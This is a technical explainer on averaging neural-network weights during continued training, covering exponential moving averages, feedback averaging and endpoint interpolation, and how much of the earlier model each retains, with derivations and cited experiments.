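# Weight averaging during continued training, compared with merging the result into the earlier model

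## Continued training, forgetting, and three ways to average weights

Weight averaging techniques combine several copies of a neural network into one by averaging each parameter across the copies. The copies usually come from different moments of one training run, or from before and after a further round of training. Researchers first used averaging to smooth out the randomness of training. It can also help preserve a model's existing abilities. A model tends to lose some of them when a developer trains it further, and an average that includes earlier copies can restore some of those abilities.

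A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes these numbers in small steps. At each step the optimiser, the program that makes the changes, takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient g, the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights the other way:

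θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The working weights are the ones the optimiser is updating, and their successive values form the training path. The path jitters because every batch is different. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point on the path.

Continued training is any further training of an already trained model. It can be more pretraining on text, fine-tuning on examples of a task, or reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards for its outputs. The model at the start is the predecessor, θ_old, and the model at the end is θ_new.

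### Why a model forgets

A model uses the same weights for old abilities and new ones. To a first approximation, one gradient step on new data changes the error on an old task by −η times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients, where η is the learning rate. The old error therefore falls if the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and rises if it is more. Plain further training, also called sequential fine-tuning, minimises only the new error, so it does nothing to offset a rise in the old one.

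A model can forget earlier training even when the new data doesn't obviously conflict with the old. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and answers. Before they adjusted the training settings, the resulting model failed to refuse about 16% of harmful test prompts.

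How much a model forgets varies widely. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, on 12 public benchmarks. Most of the earlier studies they surveyed had reported severe forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in pipelines that developers use, with larger losses in cultural knowledge. Some of the loss occurred because answers became harder to extract. For example, a model with extra training on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue into code. Showing the model a few worked examples first reduced the problem, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

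The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the earlier training data into the new training. It often works well, but it requires having the data, and people who download an open model usually get little of its training data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that the high-quality safety data behind aligned models are generally inaccessible, and Kim and colleagues call replay impractical where privacy matters. Penalty methods do not fully remove the need for earlier data. Elastic weight consolidation, the best known, discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that it needs an extra pass over that task's data to estimate which weights mattered.

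Replay also takes computing time. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (Hickok, 2025) reports that replaying one old example for each new one doubles the computation needed for training. Replaying fewer examples adds less. In one experiment in *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025), replay added 1.2 million tokens of training to about 6 million. Averaging needs no old examples and almost no extra computation, but it does need memory for another set of weights, which can be far more than replay needs to store its examples. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Kleiman and colleagues put the extra copy at 6.88 gigabytes and a replay store of 500 text examples at about 0.3 megabytes.

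(Averaging does not remove the need for old *tests*. Someone still has to choose how much of the predecessor to keep, and that is guesswork without some measure of the abilities at stake.)

### Three procedures

Take a run of four steps:

θ_old → θ₁ → θ₂ → θ₃ → θ_new

Suppose the model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves to 4, 6, 7 and finally 8.

A **shadow average** is kept alongside the working weights and doesn't affect their path. The usual kind is an exponential moving average (EMA). After every step, the new average is β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the current working weights, where β is the decay. With β = 0.5 and a start at θ_old, the average goes from 0 to 2, 4, 5.5 and 6.75. Real decays are much closer to 1. The optimiser still ends at 8, but the developer evaluates or releases the model at 6.75. *EMASAM* (2026) uses EMA in this sense, with a "shadow model"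 that often replaces the working weights at evaluation or inference.

A shadow average has no effect on the run, so it can be computed after the run ends. *SwaFlow* (2026) reconstructs one for a 3-billion-parameter language model from states saved every 20 billion tokens. The average lowered cross-entropy on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, from 1.006 to 0.968. Because this was a pretraining run, the result is evidence that averaging improves the model on the kind of data it is being trained on, but it doesn't show whether averaging helps the model retain what it learned earlier. Checkpoint averaging, a plain mean of the last few saved copies, belongs to the same family.

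**Feedback averaging** changes the path that training takes. Suppose that after the second step, at 6, the developer mixes the working weights half and half with the predecessor and replaces them with the result, 3. The optimiser takes its third step from 3, using a gradient computed there, so the 7 and the 8 of the original run never occur. The working weights can also be mixed with something other than the predecessor. Sequential fine-tuning with averaging (SFA), introduced by Kleiman and colleagues, uses an earlier checkpoint that stays fixed throughout the task. Lookahead, an older optimisation method that they tested alongside SFA, uses a slow copy of the weights that moves along with training.

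**Endpoint interpolation** uses only the earlier model and the final one. The developer lets the run finish and then computes (1−α)θ_old + αθ_new once. With the mixing weight α at 0.5, the example gives 4. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the operation makes sense only because the two models share a starting point, which tends to keep them in one connected region of low error.

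| Procedure | What it mixes | When | Does training continue from the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow average | Working weights from many steps of one run | During the run, or later from checkpoints | No |
| Feedback averaging | Working weights and a reference copy | At intervals during the run | Yes |
| Endpoint interpolation | The predecessor and the finished model | Once, after the run | No |

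The first and third rows differ in a way that the one-weight example can't show. With one weight, the shadow average of 6.75 is also an interpolation between 0 and 8. With billions of weights, the training path bends, so an average of points along it will generally lie off the straight line from θ_old to θ_new.

The last column affects how easily a developer can tune each method. With merging, a developer can try twenty values of α on one finished run. Shadow averages are nearly as flexible, since a developer can keep several with different decays during one run, as *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) recommends. Changing the strength or timing of feedback averaging requires retraining, because the averaging affects every later gradient.

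### Where the procedures came from

The oldest idea is to average the whole training path. Ruppert proposed it in 1988, and Polyak arrived at it independently; his analysis with Juditsky appeared in 1992. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026) recounts that they showed that, under suitable conditions, the average attains the best possible variance in the long run, even with fairly large steps. Early points lie far from the solution and pull a full average back towards the start, so later practice favoured recent points. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formally analyses the resulting trade-off between lag behind the run's progress and leftover noise. In 1996 Utans averaged the weights of neural networks to imitate a group of models with the computation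 needed to run one; the conference tutorial *Model Merging* (Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone) includes this work. In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging, which averages selected points from a run with a constant or cyclical learning rate, and found that it led to flatter solutions that did better on unseen data. Interpolation with a pretrained model dates from 2021, when Wortsman and colleagues circulated WiSE-FT, which mixes a fine-tuned model with the model it was tuned from; they published it the following year.

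### What "EMA" refers to

The three procedures have separate histories, but the literature calls all of them "EMA". In *EMASAM* the term means a shadow average. *Switch EMA* (2024) puts the average back into the model being trained, for instance after every pass through the data, which makes it feedback averaging. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024), "EMA-merge" is a single interpolation per task, between the model before training on that task and the model after it. Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, likewise use "EMA" for a running merge of finished models, one for each task.

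Some uses fit two categories. Hickok keeps a shadow average during each task and replaces the working weights with it when the task ends, so across a sequence of tasks it is also feedback. EMA-merge fits both categories too, because training on the next task starts from the merged model. The terms are also used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues call their method "EMA momentum" and add that it can count as "parameter merging", but their equations describe a shadow average, updated alongside ordinary training. (In most writing on optimisers, momentum is a running average of gradients, which does alter each step.) Conversely, *Extra-Merge* (2026) applies the term "model merging" to averaging checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

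Copying a setting from one method to another can change how much of the new training is kept. A decay of 0.999, applied at each of several hundred steps, keeps a good part of the new training. The same 0.999, used as the old model's share in a single interpolation, sets α to 0.001 and discards nearly all of it. The symbols also differ between papers. Hickok writes the decay as λ and Kim and colleagues write it as η, while γ in *Extra-Merge* is the share of the *new* weights. A report that "EMA" reduces forgetting is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which weights were averaged and whether training continued from the average.

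### Measuring retention and adaptation

Retention is how well a model still does what its predecessor could do. Adaptation is how well it does what the continued training was meant to teach. For a sequence of N tasks, let a(t, j) be the score on task j after stage t of training. The usual summary of lost retention is signed forgetting, here in the form that Kleiman and colleagues use:

F = the average, over the earlier tasks j, of [best a(t, j) before the final stage − a(N, j)]

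The search for the best score starts at the stage that taught task j. With one old task and one new one, F is the predecessor's score on the old task minus the new model's score on it. The measure comes from Chaudhry and colleagues, who use an example to explain why they chose the *best* earlier score. A model scores 0.7 on its first task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as three more tasks follow. Forgetting is 0.3, the drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Measured from the score straight after the first task, it would be 0.2, missing the temporary improvement. F is "signed" because it is negative when later training helps an old task.

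A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. Suppose a predecessor scores 80 on mathematics and 40 on law, and we train it on law in two ways. Model A ends at 80 and 40, and model B at 76 and 88. Forgetting is 0 for A and 4 for B, so a table that reports only forgetting ranks A first, even though A learned nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with "intransigence", the failure to learn a new task, which they measure by subtracting the model's score from that of a reference model with access to all the data. Kleiman and colleagues report the average score on each task just after the model has learned it. Udandarao and colleagues use 41 datasets to measure adaptation and 22 others to measure retention.

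Pairing retention scores with adaptation scores is especially important for averaged models, because each averaging procedure has a setting that returns the predecessor unchanged. For endpoint interpolation, that setting is α = 0, which guarantees zero forgetting. A retention score therefore means little without the adaptation score at the same setting. A fair comparison of two procedures compares their retention at equal adaptation, or their adaptation at equal retention.

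A benchmark average can also hide losses on individual questions. Harmon and colleagues count the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and those that went the other way. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but has lost twelve and gained twelve. Its score is unchanged, so signed forgetting is zero. Some of the twelve losses will be questions the model had first answered correctly by luck. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of all questions lost this way as the error rate before training, divided by the number of wrong options, times the error rate afterwards. Here that is 0.3 / 3 × 0.3, or three questions in a hundred. The other nine would be questions the model could answer before training and now gets wrong.

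## How a running average smooths training, and how much of the old model it keeps

An exponential moving average (EMA) combines the weights from every earlier state of a training run, including the predecessor. The decay β and the number of steps set each state's share, so a developer can calculate the shares before training starts. These shares determine how much training noise the average removes and how much of the predecessor it keeps. A common decay can remove much of the noise while keeping almost nothing of the predecessor.

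### The average as a weighted sum

Write m(t) for the average after step t, with m(0) = θ_old. The update rule is then

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1−β) · θ(t)

Replacing m(t−1) with its own formula gives β² · m(t−2) + (1−β)β · θ(t−1) + (1−β) · θ(t). Repeating this back to the start gives, after T steps,

m(T) = β^T · θ_old + the sum over t = 1 to T of (1−β) · β^(T−t) · θ(t)

After T steps, the newest weights have a share of 1−β, each older copy has β times the share of the copy after it, and the predecessor has β^T. The shares add up to one. In the earlier one-weight example, where β was 0.5 and the weight went from 0 to 4, 6, 7 and 8, the predecessor's share is 1/16 and the later shares are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The weighted average is 6.75, as before. With realistic decays, the shares fall far more slowly, halving every 69 steps at β = 0.99 and every 693 steps at β = 0.999.

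*Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion* (Patsenker, Li and Kluger, 2023) gives a physical picture of the same rule. A spring pulls the average towards the working weights, and damping stops it from overshooting. The working weights have infinite mass, so the spring can't move them. Giving them a finite mass turns the method into a form of feedback averaging. The average catches up if the working weights stop moving, but trails them by a steady distance if they keep moving at a steady speed.

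### Lag and noise

That trailing distance is the price of smoothing. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues imagine repeating a training run many times from the same start, with the data in a different order each time. At step t the runs have a mean position μ(t), and any single run deviates from it by some random amount ε(t). Now take any average that gives share w(d) to the copy that is d steps old. Its distance from the mean position at the end of training has two parts:

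average − μ(T) = −[μ(T) − Σ w(d) · μ(T−d)] + Σ w(d) · ε(T−d)

The term in brackets is the lag, the real progress the average loses by including old copies of the model. The last sum is the remaining noise.

Both parts become simple under two assumptions. If the mean position moves by the same amount at every step, the lag equals that amount times the mean age of the copies, Σ d · w(d). If the deviations all have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the average keeps a fraction Σ w(d)² of the variance of a single copy. For an EMA that has run long enough for the predecessor's share to vanish, and for a uniform average of the last M copies, the results are:

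| | Mean age, in steps | Share of noise variance left |
|---|---|---|
| EMA with decay β | β/(1−β) | (1−β)/(1+β) |
| Uniform average of M copies | (M−1)/2 | 1/M |

The EMA and the uniform average agree in both columns when M = (1+β)/(1−β). An EMA with β = 0.99 therefore matches a uniform average of 199 copies. Each lags by 99 steps and leaves about 0.5% of the noise variance, so a typical fluctuation shrinks to about 7% of its original size.

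Wang and colleagues worked out that shares declining in a straight line to zero leave the least noise for a given lag, so neither average is the best possible. For a lag of 99 steps, their formula spreads the shares over 298 copies and leaves 0.45% of the variance instead of 0.5%. This small gain requires storing 298 copies, whereas an EMA needs only one.

How much lag is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. Wang and colleagues study quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so adds error. They compared linear and uniform averages on a language model with 125 million parameters. The average with less lag did better when weights were stored in 4 bits, but the one with less noise did better at 2 bits.

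### What correlation does to the smoothing

The 0.5% is a best case, because the fluctuations at successive training steps are correlated. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so a chance deviation persists until later gradients correct it. In a direction where the error surface has curvature λ, a step with learning rate η removes a fraction ηλ of the deviation. The correlation between neighbouring steps is therefore ρ = 1 − ηλ, and between steps k apart it is ρ^k.

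Adding up the correlated terms multiplies the EMA's leftover variance by (1 + ρβ)/(1 − ρβ). The effect is large. By calculation, an EMA with β = 0.99 leaves these shares of the variance:

| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Noise variance left at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 8.7% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

An average can only cancel fluctuations that change sign within its window. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) shows that, for a general averaging scheme, averaging narrows the spread in a given direction if the averaging time exceeds the time a deviation in that direction takes to die away. Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, find the same condition for linear regression. In a long training run, the noise that remains in each direction is of the order of 1−β or ηλ,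 whichever is smaller. Where ηλ is below 1−β, the EMA does no better than the last working weights, up to a constant factor.

For the same reason, copies from neighbouring steps are partly redundant. *Iterative Averaging in the Quest for Best Test Error* (2020) shows that when the noise is dependent, averaging keeps its benefit if the copies are far enough apart, which favours large learning rates and perhaps averaging less often than every step. Consistent with this, *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* reports that for image classifiers, updating the average every 16 steps gave the same results as updating it every step.

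Wang and colleagues measured the correlation in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained one copy for 500 steps, split it into 16 runs with different data orders, and compared the deviations of those runs over time. At a batch size of 32, deviations 500 steps apart had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.12. This supports treating copies 500 steps apart, like those in the language model experiments, as nearly independent, but gives much less support for doing so with an EMA updated at every step. If the correlation fell at a constant rate to 0.11 over 500 steps, it would be about 0.996 between consecutive steps, and an EMA with β = 0.99 would leave roughly 70% of the variance. A single rate is a crude approximation because the network changes faster in some directions than in others, but the calculation shows how far a real run can be from the independent case.

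### Why smoothing is not retention

Smoothing moves a model towards the centre of its recent path, so how much of the earlier model it keeps depends on how far that path has moved from the earlier model. Suppose that the error on an old task equals the square of one weight's distance from its old value. Training has moved the weight 10 units away on average, and it fluctuates around that position with a variance of 4. The expected error is 100 + 4 = 104. Perfect smoothing removes the variance, which leaves an error of 100. Averaging the fluctuating weight equally with its old value halves its distance from that value, which reduces the expected error to 26.

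An EMA can do both jobs, but it gives the predecessor a direct share only while β^T is not small. Take T = 740, the approximate number of updates in the law stage of Kleiman and colleagues' Math-to-Law experiment. The predecessor's share is

0.99^740 ≈ 0.0006

0.999^740 ≈ 0.48

These two decays look similar, and both fall within the usual range of 0.9 to 0.9999 given in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*. But one produces a smoothed version of the new model, while the other produces a mixture in which the old model has nearly half the weight.

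The intermediate copies also matter, since early ones are still close to the predecessor. Suppose that training moves along a straight line from θ_old to θ_new at constant speed. The average then trails the final weights by its mean age, counting the predecessor as T steps old. As a fraction of the whole distance, the average has moved

1 − β(1 − β^T) / ((1−β)T)

With T = 740, this comes to about 87% for β = 0.99 and only 29% for β = 0.999, by calculation rather than measurement. On such a path, the EMA with β = 0.999 is the same model as an endpoint interpolation with mixing weight α = 0.29.

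The 13% of the distance that the EMA with β = 0.99 has not covered is almost entirely due to lag, and this share shrinks as the run gets longer. After 7,400 steps, the average still trails by 99 steps, but that is only 1.3% of the distance. Lag can therefore preserve a little of the old model in a short run, but very little in a long one.

In real runs, the weights rarely move at a constant speed, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Most of the movement therefore comes earlier, and the late copies lie close to θ_new. If the distance covered at each step is proportional to the learning rate, and the learning rate falls to zero along half a cosine wave, the averages move about 98% of the way to θ_new at β = 0.99 and 40% at β = 0.999. Kleiman and colleagues used a cosine schedule after a short warm-up, and their EMA with β = 0.999 scored close to an endpoint interpolation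 with α = 0.5 in both mathematics and law. We would expect similar scores from the calculation, although they don't prove that the weights are similar.

It is uncertain how straight a real path is. Wang and colleagues compared nine successive stretches of progress in their digit network and found that every pair pointed in broadly the same direction, less than 90 degrees apart, which still leaves room for a good deal of bending. β^T does not depend on the path.

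The predecessor's share, β^T, depends on how often the average is updated, because T counts those updates, which may be fewer than the optimiser's steps. If a developer updates the average only every 16 steps and leaves β at 0.999, a run of 740 steps contains 46 updates, and the predecessor's share rises from 48% to about 95%. A longer run lowers the share. Keeping it at a chosen value s requires β = s^(1/T), so a share of one half requires β ≈ 0.99906 over 740 updates and β ≈ 0.999906 over 7,400. Patsenker and colleagues propose a similar adjustment, making the spring's stiffness inversely proportional to the length of the run, but their aim is to make the average behave alike in short and long runs.

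Giving the old model a large weight can also make an average look better at smoothing than it is. With β = 0.999 and 740 steps, the noise formula gives a leftover variance of about 1/2,588, assuming independent fluctuations. The run produced only 740 copies, and no average of those copies alone could reduce the variance that much. The extra reduction comes from θ_old, which is fixed and so adds no noise. Li and Gu make this point about decays very close to 1, where part of the drop in variance comes from the weight on the starting point and doesn't help the model learn.

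Li and Gu aim to bring the model close to the best solution for the data it is training on, so they count any remaining influence of the starting point as error. The advantage they see for EMA in "continual learning" is that this error falls exponentially without the developer having to know in advance when training will end. A uniform average of the last part of a run matches that rate only if the developer chooses where to start averaging based on the run's length. Someone trying to preserve the old model may want some of the starting point's influence to remain.

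### Averages that remove the starting point

The same difference in aims explains why many EMA tools discount the starting weights. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, which are not worth keeping. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), which concerns image generators, notes that very long EMAs put noticeable weight on the early stages of training, when the network is still mostly random. It replaces the exponential shares with ones that grow as a power of training time, so the starting weights always have a share of exactly zero. In continued training, however, the starting weights are a working model, and retention requires them to have a share in the average.

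Bias correction is the usual way to reach a zero share while keeping the exponential form. PaddlePaddle's *ExponentialMovingAverage*, part of a deep learning library, starts the average at zero instead of at θ_old. The shares of the trained weights then add up to only 1 − β^T, which pulls the average towards zero, and dividing by 1 − β^T makes them add up to one again. Call the corrected average c(T). The ordinary EMA that starts at the predecessor is related to it by

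m(T) = β^T · θ_old + (1 − β^T) · c(T)

This holds for any path, so an ordinary EMA always interpolates between the predecessor and a smoothed version of the new model, with a weight of α = 1 − β^T on the smoothed model. For β = 0.999 and T = 740, α is 0.52. Bias correction sets α to 1.

The corrected average differs from θ_new because it still includes weights from early in the run. Raising β can't return it to the predecessor, because as β approaches 1, the corrected average approaches a plain mean of all the trained weights. On a straight path at constant speed, that mean lies about halfway between the predecessor and θ_new. The table gives calculated values for such a path over 740 steps.

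| Decay β | Predecessor's share in ordinary EMA | Distance moved by ordinary EMA | Distance moved by bias-corrected EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0006 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.995 | 0.02 | 74% | 76% |
| 0.998 | 0.23 | 48% | 62% |
| 0.999 | 0.48 | 29% | 56% |
| 0.9999 | 0.93 | 4% | 51% |

At β = 0.99 the correction makes no visible difference, because the predecessor's share is already almost zero. At β = 0.999 it nearly doubles the distance moved. The correction also removes the apparent extra smoothing. If the fluctuations are independent, the leftover variance at β = 0.999 rises from 1/2,588 to about 1/708, close to the 1/740 of a plain mean.

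Software libraries differ in which average they compute by default. Kauldron's *kd.optim.ema_params*, which averages model weights during training, applies bias correction unless the user turns it off. *EMA* in Flax, a neural network library, starts from the parameters the user supplies and applies no correction by default. It offers a warm-up, in which the average follows the working weights more closely at first so that it is "less dominated by the initial parameters". Under Flax's published schedule, with β = 0.999 and 740 updates, a warm-up of 100 updates cuts the predecessor's share of the average from 48% to about 32%, and a warm-up lasting the whole run cuts it to under 1%. Two developers can therefore report the same decay and number of steps but release models that contain very different amounts of the predecessor.

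Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, go further and subtract part of the starting point. Their method, the bias-corrected exponential moving average (BEMA), aims to remove lag as well as noise. The idea is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose that training pulls the weight towards its best value θ* at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, with a constant a, and ignore the noise. Adding up the movement over a run of length T gives

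θ(T) − θ(0) = aT · (θ* − mean of θ over the run)

and therefore

θ* = mean of θ over the run + (θ(T) − θ(0)) / (aT)

The plain mean falls short of θ* by exactly the last term, so adding that term removes the lag. Block and Zhang prove that, with noise included and a known, the corrected mean is the best unbiased estimate of θ* from a single run. In a large model, the constant a differs by direction and takes too much computation to estimate, so they replace 1/(aT) with a single number k that declines during training, and add k · (θ(T) − θ(0)) to an EMA.

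A positive k reduces the predecessor's share from β^T to β^T − k, which is negative once β^T falls below k. On the straight path of 740 steps, adding the term with k = 0.25 to an ordinary EMA with β = 0.99 would move the result from 87% to 112% of the distance from θ_old to the finished model. Overshooting makes sense if training stopped short of the best solution for the new data, but it works against retention because it moves the model further from θ_old, whereas endpoint interpolation moves it back.

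Block and Zhang tried BEMA while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Tulu-3-SFT, a large set of instructions and answers. They tested the model on reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics and high-school subjects. BEMA reached higher accuracy in fewer steps than both an ordinary EMA and training without averaging. A larger correction generally helped up to a point, but the largest one they tried on reading comprehension made performance collapse, probably because the simple model of the error surface no longer held.

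Those results concern adaptation. Block and Zhang chose the mathematics and high-school tests partly because earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on Tulu-3-SFT improves scores on them, and they did not test abilities that the fine-tuning might have damaged. Whether BEMA causes more forgetting than an ordinary EMA is therefore untested. The negative share suggests that it would in cases where moving away from the predecessor harms an old ability.

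## Choosing the window, the decay and the learning-rate schedule

A developer setting up a running average of the weights has to choose how often to save a copy, how much each copy counts, how far back the average should go, where to store the copies, and whether to lower the learning rate too. Most published advice comes from researchers who wanted the best model for the data they were training on. Following that advice works well for smoothing out training noise, but it keeps almost nothing of the earlier model.

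### What to save, and how often

The most flexible approach is to save copies of the weights during an ordinary run and average them afterwards. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping mostly did this in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) because it let them try many averages without retraining. The average includes only the weights; the optimiser's state stays with the latest unaveraged checkpoint, which the developer needs to resume training. Keeping the predecessor is also useful, since an average of late checkpoints normally leaves it out.

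Some large models have a router, a small component that sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. Averaging a router is not obviously safe, but SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean language model with 688 billion parameters, found that including the router in the average worked better than leaving it out.

Checkpoints need some distance between them because neighbouring steps share most of their noise, but the exact distance may not matter much. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued training language models on sequences of 32,768 tokens (word fragments), up from 4,096. For a model with 1.22 billion parameters, they averaged the last four checkpoints and varied the gap between them from about 0.8 to 4.1 billion tokens of training. They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error, on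 words that depend on distant context. Mean perplexity was 2.284 without weight averaging, 2.210 with the narrowest gap and 2.198 with the widest, so averaging with the narrowest gap reduced perplexity about six times as much as widening the gap did.

### Uniform or exponential weights

Latest weight averaging (LAWA), which Jean Kaddour proposed in 2022, uniformly averages the most recent copies of the model's weights. In theory it smooths and lags much like an EMA with a matching window, and the choice between them seems to matter little in practice.

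*Extra-Merge* makes the strongest case for uniform weights. In a test on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, a uniform average of eight checkpoints, taken 500 steps apart, had a lower and steadier loss than two EMAs, which gave the newest checkpoint a weight of 0.1 and 0.2. But the windows differed, because those EMAs correspond to uniform averages of 19 and 9 checkpoints by the matching rule from the previous section. The second is close to eight, but it still gives about 17% of its weight to checkpoints older than the eight in the uniform average, and checkpoints that old make the average worse while the loss is still falling.

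*Extra-Merge* also averaged ten checkpoints of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, and tested the results on four reasoning benchmarks. The mean score was 56.88 for the last checkpoint, 57.07 for the uniform average, and 56.76 and 56.94 for the two EMAs, so the differences were tiny. The paper's own method, which moves beyond the averages in the direction they were already moving, scored 57.47. However, it used the mean benchmark score to choose how far to move, which biases that result upward. Moving further forward also takes the model away from its predecessor, and neither the benchmarks nor the loss measurements compared it with an earlier stage of training.

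Qiao and colleagues compared more kinds of averages, using 25 checkpoints from the continued training of a smaller model. Two of the methods, TIES and DARE, come from research on merging models trained for different tasks. TIES keeps only the largest changes to the weights and resolves conflicts in their direction, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. The table gives the best setting tried for TIES and DARE.

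| Method | Perplexity on words that need distant context |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint, no averaging | 3.6233 |
| EMA, β = 0.9 per checkpoint | 3.4720 |
| 1−√ weights, which favour recent checkpoints | 3.4724 |
| DARE | 3.5217 |
| TIES | 3.7950 |

TIES did worse than no averaging. Qiao and colleagues suggest that its trimming, like DARE's random dropping, discards small changes that built up consistently over the run. Checkpoints from one run have few conflicts, so resolving them helps little. The team chose a uniform average of the last four checkpoints, partly because it needs the least storage.

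### How long a window

The broadest evidence on window length comes from Ajroldi and colleagues, who tested averaging on seven workloads from AlgoPerf, a benchmark suite for training algorithms. Each workload combines a model, a dataset and a demanding target score. The seven cover advertising clicks, medical images, image classification, graphs, translation and two speech recognition models. Ajroldi and colleagues added averaging to a well-tuned optimiser, NadamW, without changing its settings.

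With averaging, the models reached their targets in an average of 78% of the steps they needed without it. The estimated compute for the whole suite fell from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with LAWA and 540 with an EMA, a reduction of about 15%. A developer gets this reduction only by stopping once the averaged model is good enough. When Ajroldi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and compared the best scores, averaging improved them only slightly, except in translation, where the gain was larger.

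The window is the number of weight copies averaged times the steps between them, divided by the length of the run. A window of about 1% worked best across workloads, although this was tested only with LAWA. Many other lengths did nearly as well, particularly for graphs and medical images. Very short windows left too much noise, and very long ones included too many outdated copies.

In a 10,000-step run, a 1% window could be ten copies taken ten steps apart. The EMA with the same lag and smoothing has β ≈ 0.82 if it updates every ten steps, or β ≈ 0.98 if it updates every step.

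A window covering 1% of the run preserves essentially nothing of the predecessor directly. For an EMA updated at every step with decay β, the predecessor's share of the average after T steps is β^T. If the EMA is matched to a window of M steps, that share is roughly e^(−2T/M), or about e^(−200) when M is 1% of T, however long the run is. The average trails the current weights by only about half a percent of the run. A developer who wants to keep old abilities therefore needs a far slower average, or has to mix in the predecessor after training.

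The 1% rule may also not transfer to continued training, even for smoothing. By the same definition, the widest window in Qiao and colleagues' spacing test covered 17% of the run at the end of training and a larger share earlier, yet on average it did slightly better than the narrower ones. Their learning rate was a tenth of the peak rate in the original pretraining, so the weights were probably moving slowly enough that including old copies did little harm to the average.

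### Memory and precision

An EMA needs memory for one extra copy of the weights, while LAWA needs a copy for every checkpoint in its queue. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* puts the extra copy at about 90 megabytes, so keeping several EMAs at once takes little memory. For the much larger A.X K2, one copy at 32 bits per weight would take about 2.75 terabytes by calculation, and six copies would take about 16.5 terabytes.

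The average can be kept in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory, as Ajroldi and colleagues did when they averaged during training. Their simple implementation paused training during each transfer, but they note that DeepSeek had already used background transfers.

The numerical precision of the average matters more than its location. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the number being changed. Each update moves an EMA with β = 0.999 only a thousandth of the way to the working weights. If the developer stores the average in bfloat16, rounding will erase the update unless the working weight differs from the average by at least about twice the average's size. Most of the weights would stay frozen at θ_old, and this bug would look like excellent retention on a test of old abilities.

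Keeping the average in 32 bits avoids the problem. *QAM* (2026), a study of merging pretraining checkpoints, sums them in 32 bits and converts only the finished model to bfloat16. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) also sums its checkpoints in 32 bits.

### Why averaging resembles learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run lets the weights settle down. Averaging has a similar effect, which is easiest to see by rewriting a uniform average of four checkpoints, with θ₁ the oldest and θ₄ the newest:

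average = θ₁ + ¾(θ₂ − θ₁) + ½(θ₃ − θ₂) + ¼(θ₄ − θ₃)

The average includes three quarters of the update from the first stretch of training after θ₁, half of the second and a quarter of the third. Shrinking those updates linearly towards zero, as a linearly decaying learning rate does, would give the same result. An EMA shrinks them along a curve, including only 1 − β of the newest update but nearly all of an update made long ago.

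The effect on noise is similar too. In the simplified model that *Extra-Merge* uses, each step adds fresh noise with variance η²σ² while removing the usual fraction ηλ of the existing deviation. These two effects balance when the variance of the deviation is

ησ² / (2λ − ηλ²)

For small steps, the variance is roughly ησ²/(2λ). Cutting the learning rate to an eighth cuts the variance to about an eighth, and so does averaging eight copies saved far enough apart in training. The lower learning rate also slows any progress the model still has to make. Averaging lets training continue at the full learning rate, but the averaged model lags slightly behind the current weights.

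Learning-rate decay differs from weight averaging because it changes the weights at which the optimiser computes later gradients. As the weights settle, those gradients become less noisy and can guide the model more precisely. Averaging can only reuse updates that the optimiser computed while the weights were still noisy.

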